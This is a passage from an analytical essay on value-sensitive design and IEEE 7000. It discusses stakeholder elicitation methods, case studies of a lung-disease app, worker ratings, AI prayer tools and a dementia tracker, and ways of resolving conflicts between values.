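Design improvements turned a refusal into an investment in only 8 of 54 decisions, which Bednar also considers a sign of bias. But teams had initially refused in only 17 of those decisions, so the improvements reversed nearly half of the refusals. Six of the nine remaining refusals came from two teams that refused throughout.

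A follow-up points to the opposite worry, that suggested improvements reassure people too easily. Thirty-one people each analysed the courier app using one ethical theory. Twenty-one would have invested before the analysis, but only 10 afterwards. When Bednar asked about a version with all the changes they had suggested, 28 would have invested, although nobody had built or tested them. The deontology group was the least willing to invest in the original design, at 25% against 33% to 36% for the other groups, but the percentages imply that it had only eight members, so one more yes would have removed the difference.

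A team can guard against both kinds of optimism by deciding, before it starts making improvements, which harms would stop the project and what evidence would show that it had fixed them. Otherwise everyone may take a long list of harms as proof that the team has dealt with the ethics.

### From three questions to an engineering standard

Spiekermann helped lead the work on IEEE 7000-2021, a standard that makes this kind of analysis part of an engineering process. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published it in September 2021, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022. arc42's *IEEE 7000-2021*, a summary for software developers, includes autonomy and human dignity among the values that the standard treats as engineering requirements. Value-based engineering is the method that puts the standard into practice. Bednar writes that the student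 study informed both the standard and the method, so the study is not an independent test of either.

Suppose a team uses the method for a courier app. The answers below are invented.

1. The team describes how the app will work, whom it will affect, and which partners and outside services it will depend on. Riders, restaurants and customers are obvious, but pedestrians belong on the list too.
2. The team answers the three ethical questions and considers the local culture. Under utilitarianism, someone points out that riders who decline deliveries may get fewer offers and earn less. Under virtue ethics, where the method asks only about harms, someone worries that riders who always follow prompts will lose initiative. Under deontology, someone proposes that nobody should have to accept a job they consider dangerous.
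3. The team groups these answers under a *core value*, here autonomy, and ranks it against the other core values it has found. It then names the *value qualities*, which are the specific ways in which the app supports or undermines autonomy for the riders. One of these is whether they can decline a job without a penalty. The team also looks for the features of the technology responsible, such as a formula that counts refusals.
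4. For each value quality, the team writes *ethical value requirements*, which are technical, organisational or social measures to protect or promote it. One might be that declining a delivery never reduces a rider's later offers.
5. The team uses risk analysis to turn this into system requirements, with a more detailed assessment if the system is high-risk. It may realise that the software could penalise refusals indirectly, through riders' response times. The system requirement would then be that the software uses neither refusals nor response times when it assigns jobs.

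An engineer can check the requirement in the last step by inspecting the assignment software's inputs. In a values hierarchy, the demand that refusals carry no penalty would still be a norm. The team keeps a register of its values so that later engineers can see why the software ignores response times.

Value-based engineering also calls for managers to take part, and to give up an investment if they can't resolve its ethical problems. This addresses the optimism Bednar observed, but only if managers are prepared to say no. The method also requires a conceptual analysis of each core value, but it doesn't settle which conception to choose. Someone who follows Raz might object that the freedom to decline a job means little to a rider with no other way to earn a living.

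### Use and evaluation

IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* describes a project in which msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy, is developing business software with an AI assistant. The client is Austria's largest private provider of educational services, which offers coaching, training and apprenticeships. Svenja Schröder, the consultancy's head of requirements engineering, says that its staff applied the IEEE 7000 standard in a series of workshops and involved the client's works council, which represents employees. The client valued the workshops as a place to raise concerns openly.

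Schröder's account is evidence that a company can fit the standard into a commercial project. It gives no example of a requirement that came from the workshops, and it does not measure whether the software treats anyone better. It is also a consultancy's description of its own work, and it appears on the website of the organisation that publishes the standard.

Two publications from March 2026 identify more general gaps. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* compares IEEE 7000 with other frameworks and finds that it covers data and training but only partly covers deployment and monitoring. The standard is also centred on developers, and it is voluntary, so a company that ignored riders' complaints after launch would not break any law by departing from it. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* describes turning abstract values into concrete requirements as still difficult, and cites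 a systematic review that found only two studies of it.

In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025), including Spiekermann, applied the standard's way of describing values to a chatbot already in use. A large European public employment service had built it on ChatGPT to give career advice. The researchers selected 187 ethically sensitive conversations from the 16,908 logged in February and March 2024 and analysed the chatbot's 593 outputs in that selection. They found nine core values and 32 ways the outputs had undermined them. For example, incorrect information undermined truthfulness.

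The chatbot also offered people a range of careers, as a rule against discrimination might require, but its recommendations subtly reinforced gender stereotypes. A team could easily miss this before launch, because each suggestion may look reasonable until someone compares what the chatbot recommends to women with what it recommends to men.

Motnikar and colleagues show that the standard's vocabulary can be used to organise real failures. They did not test whether its three ethical questions would have helped a team predict those failures, or whether a team that followed the standard would have built a better chatbot. They deliberately chose sensitive conversations, so their figures don't show how often the chatbot went wrong overall. Each researcher coded a different part of the data and discussed it with the others, so the study didn't measure how often two of them would independently have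 found the same fault. They also inferred the effects on users from the transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether a jobseeker who received a stereotyped suggestion found it demeaning or noticed nothing wrong.

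## What do affected people add, and how is it drawn out?

Someone has to ask a jobseeker whether a chatbot's career advice demeaned her to find out. But asking directly about values seldom helps, because few people have considered what dignity requires of a chatbot, and engineers can't base a design on a yes to "Is autonomy important to you?" Methods of *value elicitation*, or finding out which values a technology affects, therefore start with something people can judge, such as a feature, a story or an object.

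### Ways of asking

In a *value-oriented interview*, according to Friedman and colleagues, the researcher typically asks whether it is "all right or not all right" for a technology to do something, and why. The screening team could ask a rejected applicant whether it was all right for software to turn her down within a minute. If she objects, the team needs to know why, because different reasons call for different designs. She may think a minute is too short to assess a CV, or she may mind that no person read it. The interviewer can also describe two opposing opinions and ask which is closer to hers, or change one detail at a time. For example, in a study of online public records, researchers asked how comfortable people would be with searches by state, by city, by home address and finally by full name.

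*Value scenarios* are short stories about a technology in use. They include people who don't use it and look ahead to when it is common or has been around for years. In a project on mobile phones and safety, homeless young people wrote the scenarios themselves. Designers can write scenarios faster, but readers will then mostly respond to problems the designers had already thought of.

Card methods give people a prompt when they run out of ideas. The best-known set, the Envisioning Cards, has 32 cards on stakeholders, time, values and how widespread a technology becomes. Each card has a picture on one side and a design exercise on the other.

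In *participatory prototyping*, people respond to a rough model or make one. Researchers working on the security of heart implants showed patients a medical bracelet with the implant's password on it, a tattoo of the password as a barcode, and the same tattoo in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. They kept the models crude to suggest that the designs could still change. Patients can tell engineers whether they could bear to have a password tattooed on them, which engineers can't learn by analysing how secure the tattoo is.

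Teams can combine these methods, as in later work on phones and safety. Homeless young people, service providers and police officers made prototypes from paper and clay, then used scenarios and cards as prompts to reconsider the prototypes.

### Starting from a list

Value sensitive design often began with conceptual work and a list of values that technology commonly affects. As Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche criticized this top-down approach in 2009, arguing that designers should discover values in people's lived experience. They thought a ready-made list limits what researchers notice, and that the method gave too little guidance on empirical tools and put its steps in the wrong order. For example, a researcher who settles on "privacy" before meeting anyone may record every complaint about a shared phone as a privacy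 complaint, even if the owner's real problem is that she can't refuse to lend it. Halloran, Hornecker and colleagues made a similar case in *The value of values*, based on projects in which values emerged or changed during design.

Friedman and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that such lists are incomplete at best, and that people can misuse them to favour the listed values over others that may be equally important. But they think a list helps newcomers and makes it easier to raise values in companies that don't usually discuss them. Working without a list is also hard for people who are not used to naming values. A team could let people describe their experience first, then use the list to check for anything they missed.

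### Three stories about a lung-disease app

Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, used several of these methods on a single product in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025). Aerial is an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), whose symptoms can suddenly get much worse. The patient answers 12 questions and measures her blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. A Bayesian network combines this evidence to estimate the probability of a flare-up. The app then recommends an action, ranging from breathing exercises to contacting a professional immediately. If the risk threshold for contacting a professional is low, doctors see many patients who did not need to come, but if it is high, some patients who need help stay at home. Even with a more accurate risk estimate, the team would still have to decide where to set the threshold.

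The researchers first talked to a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients about the dilemmas of managing COPD. They used these conversations to invent two characters and write three scenarios about responsibility, the group's main concern.

Three other people then discussed the scenarios for two hours, with a list of common healthcare values for reference. Before discussing each scenario, they each spent five minutes writing down what they thought the app should do. One said that a patient shouldn't go to the doctor for every cough. The group debated whether it was fair for a smoker with severe symptoms to get more appointments than a non-smoker who looked after herself and might also want to see a doctor for social support. One participant thought the app should not discriminate by lifestyle, and that people who felt judged would be less willing to admit to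 smoking. Another pointed out that an app that ignored smoking might relieve symptoms without addressing their cause.

The researchers identified ten values from this discussion: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. "Pressure on healthcare" is a problem to relieve and hardly a value. The participants named few of the ten themselves and mostly gave personal examples. The facilitator translated some of these into value terms, checking with the participants where possible, and the researchers categorised the rest later. The list therefore partly reflects the researchers' vocabulary.

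Dignity is not among the ten. The closest idea is judgement-free care, which the researchers classed under fairness. The worry about feeling judged would fit Halbertal's account of humiliation at least as well. The label could affect the design, because a team concerned with fairness would check that smokers and non-smokers are treated equally, and an app that scolded everyone equally would pass that check.

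### Chips on a board

For the next stage the researchers kept three of the values: patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. They divided each into *contributors*, measurable things that raise or lower it. Pain and stress affect well-being, for example, while social support affects both well-being and autonomy. In a values hierarchy, a contributor would be a quantity that a requirement can refer to, like the floor area of a hen's cage, rather than a norm or a requirement itself. The researchers took the contributors from published studies because they thought people in the field would know less about validated ways of measuring values.

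A pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD then met for a workshop planned to last two and a half hours. Each chose the most important contributors from a set of cards, and the group agreed on three. They ranked these along an arrow on a board, leaving wider gaps where one mattered much more than the next. Each contributor had a strip of paper with five levels, and the group put coloured poker chips on every level to show which advice would be acceptable. Green meant care at home without medication, yellow meant medication at home, and red meant contacting a professional that day. Finally, the group discussed combinations of contributors and exceptional situations.

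The cards included pain but not shortness of breath, so the participants added it, explaining that pain is usually less relevant to COPD. The researchers had no scale for breathlessness and used the one for urgency instead. The participants also refused to let a shortage of staff affect a patient's advice. They wanted the more cautious recommendation to prevail when two contributors led to different ones, so a single red chip would send the patient to a professional whatever the other strips showed.

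That rule makes the board much more useful to an engineer. Three contributors with five levels each produce 125 combinations. If every level has one chip, the group makes only 15 decisions, and the rule settles all 125 cases. An engineer can then enter an invented patient for each combination and check the app's advice.

But the rule could also send many more patients to a doctor. Suppose each of three contributors calls for a professional on one day in ten, independently of the others. At least one will do so on about 27% of days (1 − 0.9³). With ten contributors, the figure is 65%. Real symptoms often get worse together, so the increase would be smaller, but adding a contributor cannot reduce the number of referrals.

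The rule is also less cautious than it seems, because it never adds moderate problems together. A patient who is moderately breathless, under moderate stress and without anyone to help her might have three yellow chips, but she would get the same advice as someone whose only problem was moderate breathlessness. The researchers had wondered beforehand whether loneliness should lower the threshold for seeing a doctor. Under this rule, it could do so only if it was given a red chip itself.

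### What the workshops can support

Ziegfeld and colleagues present these results mainly to illustrate their method, and they call for tests with more representative participants. Each workshop had only three participants. Those in the first worked at the researchers' institute and took part because they were available. The researchers recruited the second group from their own networks, and the only participant with COPD was also a doctor. Patients' experience influenced the scenarios through the focus group, but nobody attended either workshop solely as a patient.

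The participants' changes are also weak evidence for the value of lived experience. Any lung specialist could have told the researchers to include breathlessness. The researchers themselves give reducing breathlessness as an example of a norm for COPD elsewhere in the paper, so its absence from the cards suggests that published measures are a poor substitute for knowing the disease. The refusal to count staff shortages is a moral judgement that people without COPD could make just as well.

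A more serious problem is that the researchers counted "therapy adherence", or how closely a patient follows her treatment, as part of autonomy, although following orders is not self-government. A patient would get a perfect score for taking every dose because she is afraid of her doctor, and a poor one if she understands her medication but stops taking it because of the side effects. In an earlier pilot, participants wanted patients with moderate pain who were not taking their medication to see a doctor, who could explain why it mattered and find out whether anything was preventing them from taking it. That may be good care, but it treats refusal as a problem to solve.

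If a patient has accepted the treatment and wants to follow it but keeps forgetting, adherence could still reflect her autonomy, because it would measure her ability to carry out her own decision. The app would have to ask whether she still agreed with the plan before counting missed doses against her.

Anyone building from the results would also run into contradictions in the paper. Ziegfeld and colleagues first report that the group's final three contributors were shortness of breath, lifestyle and therapy adherence, but later write that the group left lifestyle out because it overlapped with adherence. They also ignore staff shortages, both because shortages should not limit a patient's care and because they are uncommon in COPD. If a pandemic made shortages common, the first reason would still justify leaving the app alone, but the second would no longer hold and the team would have to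 ask the participants again.

Despite these problems, people using the board had to take positions definite enough for others to criticise. Someone who thinks the app refers too many patients can point to a particular chip and ask the group to move it, which is much harder to do with a transcript of a discussion about well-being.

### Ratings that help some workers and harm others

Algorithmic management software directs workers for whole shifts, and those workers may want very different things from it. On platforms such as Uber, it assigns jobs and tracks performance, and workers may lose access if their ratings fall. In *A Capability Approach to worker dignity under Algorithmic Management*, Lamers, Meijerink and colleagues (2022) observe that most research has treated algorithmic management as a violation of intrinsic dignity, because it reduces people to numbers and uses them as means.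 They want researchers to also consider whether such software can promote *contingent dignity*, their term for a form of status dignity that people earn through what they do.

To cover both, they use the *capability approach*, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed for evaluating well-being. It focuses on what people are really able to do and be. Software is only a means to this. Whether it gives a worker a real opportunity, or *capability*, depends partly on her skills and circumstances, and she then chooses whether to take that opportunity.

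The same rating software can affect two workers differently. On TaskRabbit, a platform for odd jobs, ratings influence whom the software recommends, and workers on such platforms can fear deactivation over a bad rating that they have no chance to explain. But Lamers and colleagues also cite a study of Uber drivers who used their ratings to decide how to earn more, and whose ratings reminded them of pleasant conversations with passengers. In other research, good ratings allowed workers to charge higher fees. These findings suggest a requirement such as letting a worker respond to a bad rating before it affects which jobs she gets. This is narrower than condemning all ratings as instrumentalization, which someone might do if they applied Halbertal's list without hearing from workers.

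Lamers and colleagues therefore decline to list capabilities, arguing that workers, not scholars, should decide what a dignified working life needs. A driver who needs the money may want a stable income, while one who drives in her spare time may want to meet people. The studies they cite also suggest that the source of a list affects what is on it. A questionnaire based on Sen's theory identified opportunities to learn, set goals and make decisions. Workers in Italian logistics and food delivery also mentioned opportunities to meet co-workers and to resist managerial control. A company listing its workers' values would probably leave out resistance to managerial control.

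Nussbaum proposed a list of basic capabilities. One argument for such a list is that people who have long had little may stop expecting more. A courier who has never been able to question a pay cut may not mention that ability when a researcher asks what she values. Lamers and colleagues leave the debate about lists aside, and because their paper is conceptual, it can't show how a researcher should handle such omissions.

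Lamers went on to do fieldwork for a doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, *What algorithms cannot manage*. A Dutch organisation for people who need support with employment was trying out a game-based tool that used an algorithm to assess employees' talents. Lamers visited intermittently over two years, observing and talking with people to learn how they experienced the tool and how it affected their dignity. The length of the study is an advantage, because people who depend on an organisation for work may not criticise its software to a first-time visitor.

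The thesis also applies the standard of dignity to its own research, using a set of principles from feminist theory called Mode E. This is reasonable, because a researcher who collected employees' stories about being treated as data, and never told them what became of those stories, would also be treating them as data.

### AI for prayer

Kwon and colleagues studied what people value in prayer, an activity in which efficiency matters little. An AI service called Chowon, which offers Bible verses and interpretations that address users' concerns, has become popular among Christians in South Korea. Before designing anything, the researchers interviewed eight Korean Christians, had them keep a prayer diary for two weeks, and then interviewed them again. From the interviews and 113 diary entries, they identified four values: self-reflection, serenity, community and authenticity. By authenticity,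 participants mainly meant honesty in prayer and a genuine connection with God.

The researchers then invented four services and showed storyboards of them to 21 Korean Christians, five of whom had also kept diaries.

| Invented service | What it would do | Participants willing to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Thankful | Search the user's messages, posts and pictures for things to be thankful for | 14 of 21 |
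| Prayer of the Past | Print an old entry from the user's prayer journal at a seemingly random time | 13 of 21 |
| Question for Your Prayer | Ask probing questions about a prayer the user has written | 9 of 21 |
| Prayer of the Other | Show other people's prayers on related themes | 12 of 21 |

One of the participants' objections was that Daily Thankful would take away the purpose of a prayer of thanks, which is to look back over the day and find reasons for gratitude. A theorist could have predicted this objection from the distinction between an activity's goal and its practice, which Aizenberg and van den Hoven illustrate with a carer lifting a patient.

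Other remarks would have been much harder to predict. One woman expected that so many reasons for gratitude would give her a headache, and others thought they would feel guilty if they couldn't give thanks for all of them. One man said the religious purpose made software observing his life feel less intrusive. Some found typing out their prayers tedious, but others saw the writing as a form of reflection. One diarist, who sometimes cried while praying in church, said her prayer began to falter as soon as she realised someone could see her. A designer could use these details directly, for example by showing no more than three reasons for gratitude a day and keeping no record of the ones the user ignores.

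Kwon and colleagues conclude that AI should prompt people to reflect and leave the meaning to them. They praise Question for Your Prayer for asking questions instead of giving answers, and criticise Daily Thankful for reflecting on the user's behalf. Yet more participants were willing to use Daily Thankful than any other service, and the fewest were willing to use Question for Your Prayer, which one woman compared to an interview with a very analytical person. Someone who read only the conclusions would probably get this order of popularity wrong. The researchers reject the idea that a majority's preference would invalidate anyone else's experience, and people may be willing to use a service they also have doubts about.

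Theory can also reveal a problem that participants may not raise. The diarists often took chance events, such as a Bible verse in a sermon, as answers to prayer, and Prayer of the Past is modelled on this practice. Its printouts appear random, but software selects them to suit the user's recent concerns. Kwon and colleagues argue that not knowing how the system works gives people room to find their own meaning. But on Dworkin's account of autonomy, it matters how someone comes to hold a belief. A user who took a printout for a sign from God would be relying on a coincidence that the designers had arranged. The designers could avoid this by telling her how the software chooses, though the printout might then mean less to her.

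Some participants did not want AI in their prayers at all, because they saw prayer as between themselves and God. Kwon and colleagues treat leaving AI out as a legitimate design choice. The chips at the COPD workshop did not include that option.

### Who takes part, and what they can change

Open recruitment can still leave people out. Kwon and colleagues invited people of all faiths, in Korean and English, to keep diaries, but all eight participants were Christians in their twenties. Participants had to pray at least five times a week, which excluded people who had nearly given up on prayer and might have benefited most from help. The study paid 50,000 won, about $37, for two weeks of entries and two long interviews, so people with little free time may have stayed away too.

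Small groups can also miss a concern by chance. If one patient in five has a particular worry, there is a 51% chance that none of three randomly chosen patients has it. With eight patients, the chance is 17%. Adding participants would not help if recruitment excluded the people who have the worry. This could happen if the makers of a COPD app advertised only to people who already used health apps.

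Friedman and colleagues advise teams to list as many groups of indirect stakeholders as they can, then give priority to groups the technology affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. When people can't take part themselves, someone from the same group or an advocate should represent them. An advocate for people with severe COPD might know their needs well, but the team should still check the advocate's claims with patients who are well enough to answer a few questions at home.

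People who attend may not speak freely. Friedman and colleagues give the example of assembly-line workers, who have little control over the systems they use and need a way to contribute with as little risk as possible. Speaking freely is harder in mixed groups. A homeless young person might say less about being moved on at night if a police officer were sitting at the same table. The five minutes of private writing in the first COPD workshop gave quieter participants a chance to form their own views, but they still had to share them aloud with the group. A diary is probably better than a workshop for something as personal as prayer, because an audience can change what people say to God.

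The hardest problem is that people can be consulted without gaining any power over the outcome. In *The Digital Welfare State*, a doctoral thesis on data-driven government, Kersing (2026) argues that these government systems must be "informed by lived experience, and subject to meaningful contestation". The second condition is important because an authority can meet the first without changing anything. A city could interview fifty benefit recipients about software that flags possible fraud, quote them in a report, and launch the software as planned. The recipients would have given up their time and lent the project some legitimacy, but they would still have no way to challenge a flag.

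The COPD workshops were designed to test a method, and they also gave participants no power over a product. Ziegfeld and colleagues leave open how to turn the results into a mathematical model that could run the app. Participants' lack of power is acceptable in research if they know about it. In a commercial project, a team should tell people before they agree to take part which decisions are still open and who will make them. Afterwards, it should show them the resulting design and answer their objections in writing.

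Even a written answer leaves the final decision with the team. The employer using the CV-screening tool could share that decision by letting a panel of past applicants delay the tool's launch until a fault they had found was fixed. Panel members would need access to the test results, payment for their time, and an assurance that criticising the tool would not affect any future application.

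## What should a team do when theory, stakeholders or values conflict?

A panel with the power to delay a launch can still ask for the wrong thing, and its members can disagree. In an invented case, Joan is 78, has moderate dementia and walks alone every afternoon. She has got lost twice in three months. Her son wants her to wear a tracker that shows him where she is at all times. Joan wants to walk alone, which to her means that nobody is watching. The tracker's makers have to decide what it will show, to whom, and when.

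### What a survey leaves open

Suppose the makers survey 100 families and 80 want continuous tracking. To conclude that they should build it, the makers also need a moral premise, such as that makers ought to build what most families want. The survey can't establish that premise.

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits pressed this objection against value sensitive design in 2011. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, quote her complaint that the approach cannot distinguish genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020) lists the objection among the approach's three most prominent challenges. Critics call the mistake the naturalistic fallacy, a term from G. E. Moore. Moore, however, was attacking definitions of "good", and the point that an "ought" does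 not follow from an "is" goes back to David Hume.

The founders of value sensitive design state in their paper *Value Sensitive Design* that facts do not entail values, but they also say that values depend on the interests and desires of people within a culture. Manders-Huits replies that what people in a culture desire is also a fact about them.

Finding a value that everyone shares would not help either. Cociancig and Heuer trace how the founders moved from asserting that some values are universal to giving no definitive answer. Jacobs and Huldtgren think the answer makes no difference here, because a survey of all humanity would show only what people value, not what they should value.

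One remedy, proposed in *Value-sensitive design and global digital health*, is to separate moral values from other considerations before designing anything. The paper criticizes some writers for counting morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. It argues that moral values override other considerations, while costs and user satisfaction are only factors in a trade-off. Joan's case shows how hard it is to separate them. Her walk is a preference if she would be just as happy on a treadmill, but a matter of personal autonomy if it is the last part of the day she controls. The makers can't tell which it is just from knowing that she wants to walk, so they have to ask her why.

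Surveys are still useful despite this objection. If wearers report that they stop going out once someone can watch them, the makers have learned about a harm they might have missed. But the makers still have to state and defend the moral premise that connects such findings to a design.

### People who ask for little

Joan might also say that she doesn't mind the tracker. But her son has controlled her money, her medicines and her front-door key for several years, and she may have stopped expecting a say. Her acceptance may then be what philosophers call an *adaptive preference*, one that a person has adjusted to fit poor circumstances.

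Amartya Sen's best-known evidence for adaptive preferences comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although they had probably fared worse. Such cases are part of the argument for Nussbaum's list of basic capabilities. Manders-Huits objects that people may want things the makers have no duty to provide. People with adaptive preferences may also not ask for things the makers do owe them.

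It is hard to know when to discount an adapted preference, because everyone adapts. A climber who loses the use of her legs and takes up chess has changed her preferences to suit her circumstances, but nobody should tell her that she doesn't really like chess. A son who dismissed whatever his mother said as adaptation would have an excuse to ignore her. The makers can look for signs of adaptation without presuming to know what Joan really wants. They could let her try two versions of the tracker for a fortnight each, then ask her about both when her son is out of the room. If she prefers less tracking once she has experienced it, her earlier indifference was a poor guide to what she wants.

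### Choosing an ethical theory in advance

Jacobs and Huldtgren answer Manders-Huits by asking design teams to commit to an ethical theory. They favour *mid-level* theories, which offer a cluster of principles for one field. Their examples include the capability approach and *principlism*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's framework for medical ethics, which rests on respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. They do not recommend starting from the principle of utility or Kant's categorical imperative, which are too abstract to settle most practical questions. They also do not recommend reasoning only by comparison with earlier cases, because deciding which similarities matter requires a norm.

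The argument for this answer is that people who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree at this level. A utilitarian on the team could require Joan's consent because people usually judge their own interests best, and a Kantian could require it because she is an end in herself. The theory also supplies the premise that a survey lacks. The team then has to specify its principles, as it would the norms in a values hierarchy. Respect for autonomy might become a rule that a carer must explain the tracker to Joan on a day when she can follow the explanation, and that nobody may fit one without her knowledge. Avoiding harm might become a rule that someone must be able to find her before she is in serious danger.

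Suppose Joan refuses to wear the tracker on a freezing evening. Under principlism, each principle binds unless it conflicts with a stronger obligation, but the theory has no formula for deciding which obligation is stronger. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge that people rank and balance such principles very differently. They also leave the choice of theory to the designers, an approach that the review *Ethics and Values in Design* classes as "high designer agency". A company that had already decided to sell continuous tracking could therefore look for a theory that ranks safety first.

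*Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* (2018), a master's dissertation from Edinburgh, argues that theories such as utilitarianism and deontology work well in typical cases of a concept but fail in borderline ones. In a typical case of consent, a competent adult reads a form and signs it. Joan, who agrees on Monday and has forgotten by Tuesday, is a borderline case. The dissertation recommends *moral imagination*, an idea from the philosopher Mark Johnson, in which people extend what they know from familiar cases through metaphor and by picturing possible outcomes. That could help the makers anticipate that Joan might forget, but it gives them no way to decide between two people who picture the outcome differently, which is what they wanted a theory for.

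### Giving priority to participants

In 2012, Alan Borning and Michael Muller instead argued, according to Jacobs and Huldtgren, that researchers often hide their own values behind an impersonal voice and so claim more authority and impartiality than they have. On this view, the makers should give Joan and her son a stronger voice and be open about their own commitments. For example, an engineer whose father died after wandering off at night should tell the group.

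Friedman and colleagues recommend separating the values a project has publicly adopted from those of its designers and stakeholders. In their example, the designers of a simulation for planning land use and transport leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed to treating economic development and other values even-handedly. The team held periodic design reviews to check that it did. Using an ethical theory does not remove the need to separate these values, because somebody has to choose and apply the theory.

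They also describe a study of phone software for monitoring teenagers. Participants first took the role of a parent using the software, then that of a parent whose child had a friend with a monitored phone. Joan's son could try a similar exercise. If Joan's friend Peter joins her on a walk, the tracker also reveals his location without anyone having asked him.

The instruction to give participants priority does not settle which of them should prevail when they disagree. Joan and her son both have a claim to be heard. The son will pay for the tracker, and Joan may struggle to follow a long meeting. *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design* would have participants deliberate about their differing values instead of only reporting them. Hearing their reasons helps, because "I can't sleep for worry" calls for a different response from "the neighbours think I neglect her". If they still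 disagree after an honest discussion, the makers will have to decide whose reasons are better. A team that gives the wearer the last word is relying on a good principle about who may decide over a person's body and movements, but that principle did not come from the participants' agreement.

### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

John Rawls described a way of reasoning that starts with *considered judgments*, the moral judgments people make when they are calm, informed and have nothing to gain. People then look for principles that would explain these judgments, and where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to keep. When nothing conflicts any longer, they have reached *reflective equilibrium*. Norman Daniels defended a wider version, in which people also test their principles against background theories, such as accounts of what a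 person is.

The makers might begin with three judgments: it would be wrong to lock Joan indoors, a neighbour who finds her lost may walk her home, and her son may not hide a tracker in her shoe. Someone proposes the principle that people should prevent serious harm to Joan whenever they can do so with little effort. This fits the judgment about the neighbour, but it would also permit the hidden tracker. The makers are surer that hiding the tracker is wrong than they are of the principle, so they add a condition that Joan must know about and have accepted the means used.

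The team then tests the revised principle against the freezing evening. Last year, when she could weigh the risks, Joan accepted a tracker for nights like this, but tonight she refuses it. Under the wider version, the team has to consider whether her earlier decision has authority over her now. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote on second-order desires) thought that such a decision can, because it expresses the person's view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser objected that carers should attend to the interests of the person in front of them. A design team won't settle this dispute, but it now knows that its alarm settings depend on the answer.

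An advantage of this method is that everything is open to criticism, including survey results, theories and the engineer's gut feeling. Its weakness is that beliefs can fit together and still be wrong. A family who think old people belong indoors could adjust their principles to fit that belief and conclude that the door should be locked. Daniels's background theories make this harder but don't rule it out, and two careful groups may still reach different conclusions.

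### A floor of rights

The remaining answer is to fix some rights in advance and let stakeholders specify everything else, much as Aizenberg and van den Hoven's roadmap does with the EU Charter. For Joan, the team might guarantee that nobody uses the tracker to confine her, that she knows she is wearing it, that the company does not sell her location data, and that somebody comes when she is in danger. Joan and her son would then decide the hours, the routes and who receives an alert.

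This works better than the other answers for people who ask for little, because Joan keeps her rights whether or not she demands them, and a majority of families can't vote them away. It also leaves room for facts that only she and her son know. But rights can conflict. The Charter protects both life and liberty, and it recognises older people's right to a life of dignity and independence. Joan might not be found in time if she can take the tracker off, but a tracker she can't take off is close to an ankle tag. If the makers treat either requirement as part of the floor, they have already decided the hardest question in the case, so they need to justify the floor itself.

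These four answers are easier to combine than the debate suggests. All of them would show that the hidden tracker is wrong, provided Joan is among the participants, and none settles what to do on the freezing evening without a further judgment. The makers could start from a short list of rights, ask Joan and her son to specify the rest, and test both against cases, as Rawls described. A mid-level theory would then be useful mainly as a source of reasons. The list of rights is the one a team should not leave out, since it gives some protection to a wearer who can't or won't speak up.

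### Minimum thresholds

Even when everyone agrees on the values, there may be no design that serves them all best. Van de Poel, in an abstract published by Delft Design for Values, defines a value conflict as a situation in which different options are best according to different values, and treats it as a kind of multi-criteria decision. Suppose the makers have tested four designs with volunteers. All the figures in this example are invented.

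| Design | Time within which searchers found 95 of 100 lost wearers | Walks that nobody else could see |
|---|---|---|
| Live map: the son can look at any time | 20 minutes | 0% |
| Boundary alert: he sees her location if she leaves an agreed area | 40 minutes | 80% |
| Late alert: he sees it if she is not home 90 minutes after setting out, or if she presses a button | 100 minutes | 95% |
| Card with a phone number in her pocket | 5 hours | 100% |

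The makers could set a minimum for each value, for instance that searchers find 95 of 100 wearers within two hours and that at least 75% of walks stay unseen. The live map and the card each miss one of these minimums, which leaves the two alerts. Unlike a weighted average, minimums don't let a surplus of one value make up for a shortage of another. Nussbaum takes a similar view of basic capabilities.

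The result depends on the minimums the makers set. If they required searchers to find wearers within 30 minutes, no design would pass. They should therefore set the minimums, and give their reasons, before they see the test results. Otherwise they may choose minimums that suit the product they already want to sell.

### Value dams and flows

Friedman and colleagues describe a method in which a team first removes any option to which even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object (these objections are the *value dams*). The team then favours the remaining options that a good percentage find appealing (the *value flows*). The cautious rule from the COPD workshops, where one red chip outweighed any number of green ones, is similar.

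Suppose the makers ask 20 wearers and 20 relatives, and treat strong objections from 10% as a dam, which rules a design out. Eight wearers strongly object to the live map and ten relatives to the card, so the makers drop both designs, even if most people liked them. Only one person objects to each of the two alerts, so the makers keep both. The method protects a minority from a design that most people would accept without enthusiasm.

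But it can also miss the objections of the people who matter most. If the makers had asked 38 relatives and two wearers, and both wearers had strongly objected to the live map, they would have made up only 5% of those asked. The makers should therefore count objections separately within each group. They also need to hear the reasons, because a dam can be based on prejudice, and because people who have learned not to complain don't raise the objections that would create one.

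### Putting numbers on values

Thresholds and dams have both left the makers with two designs. The makers could choose between these by weighting the values. The *best-worst method*, which Jafar Rezaei introduced in 2015, asks a person to pick the most and least important criteria, then compare those two with each other and with each of the remaining criteria on a scale from 1 to 9. This takes 2*n* − 3 comparisons for *n* criteria, so six criteria need nine comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 15.

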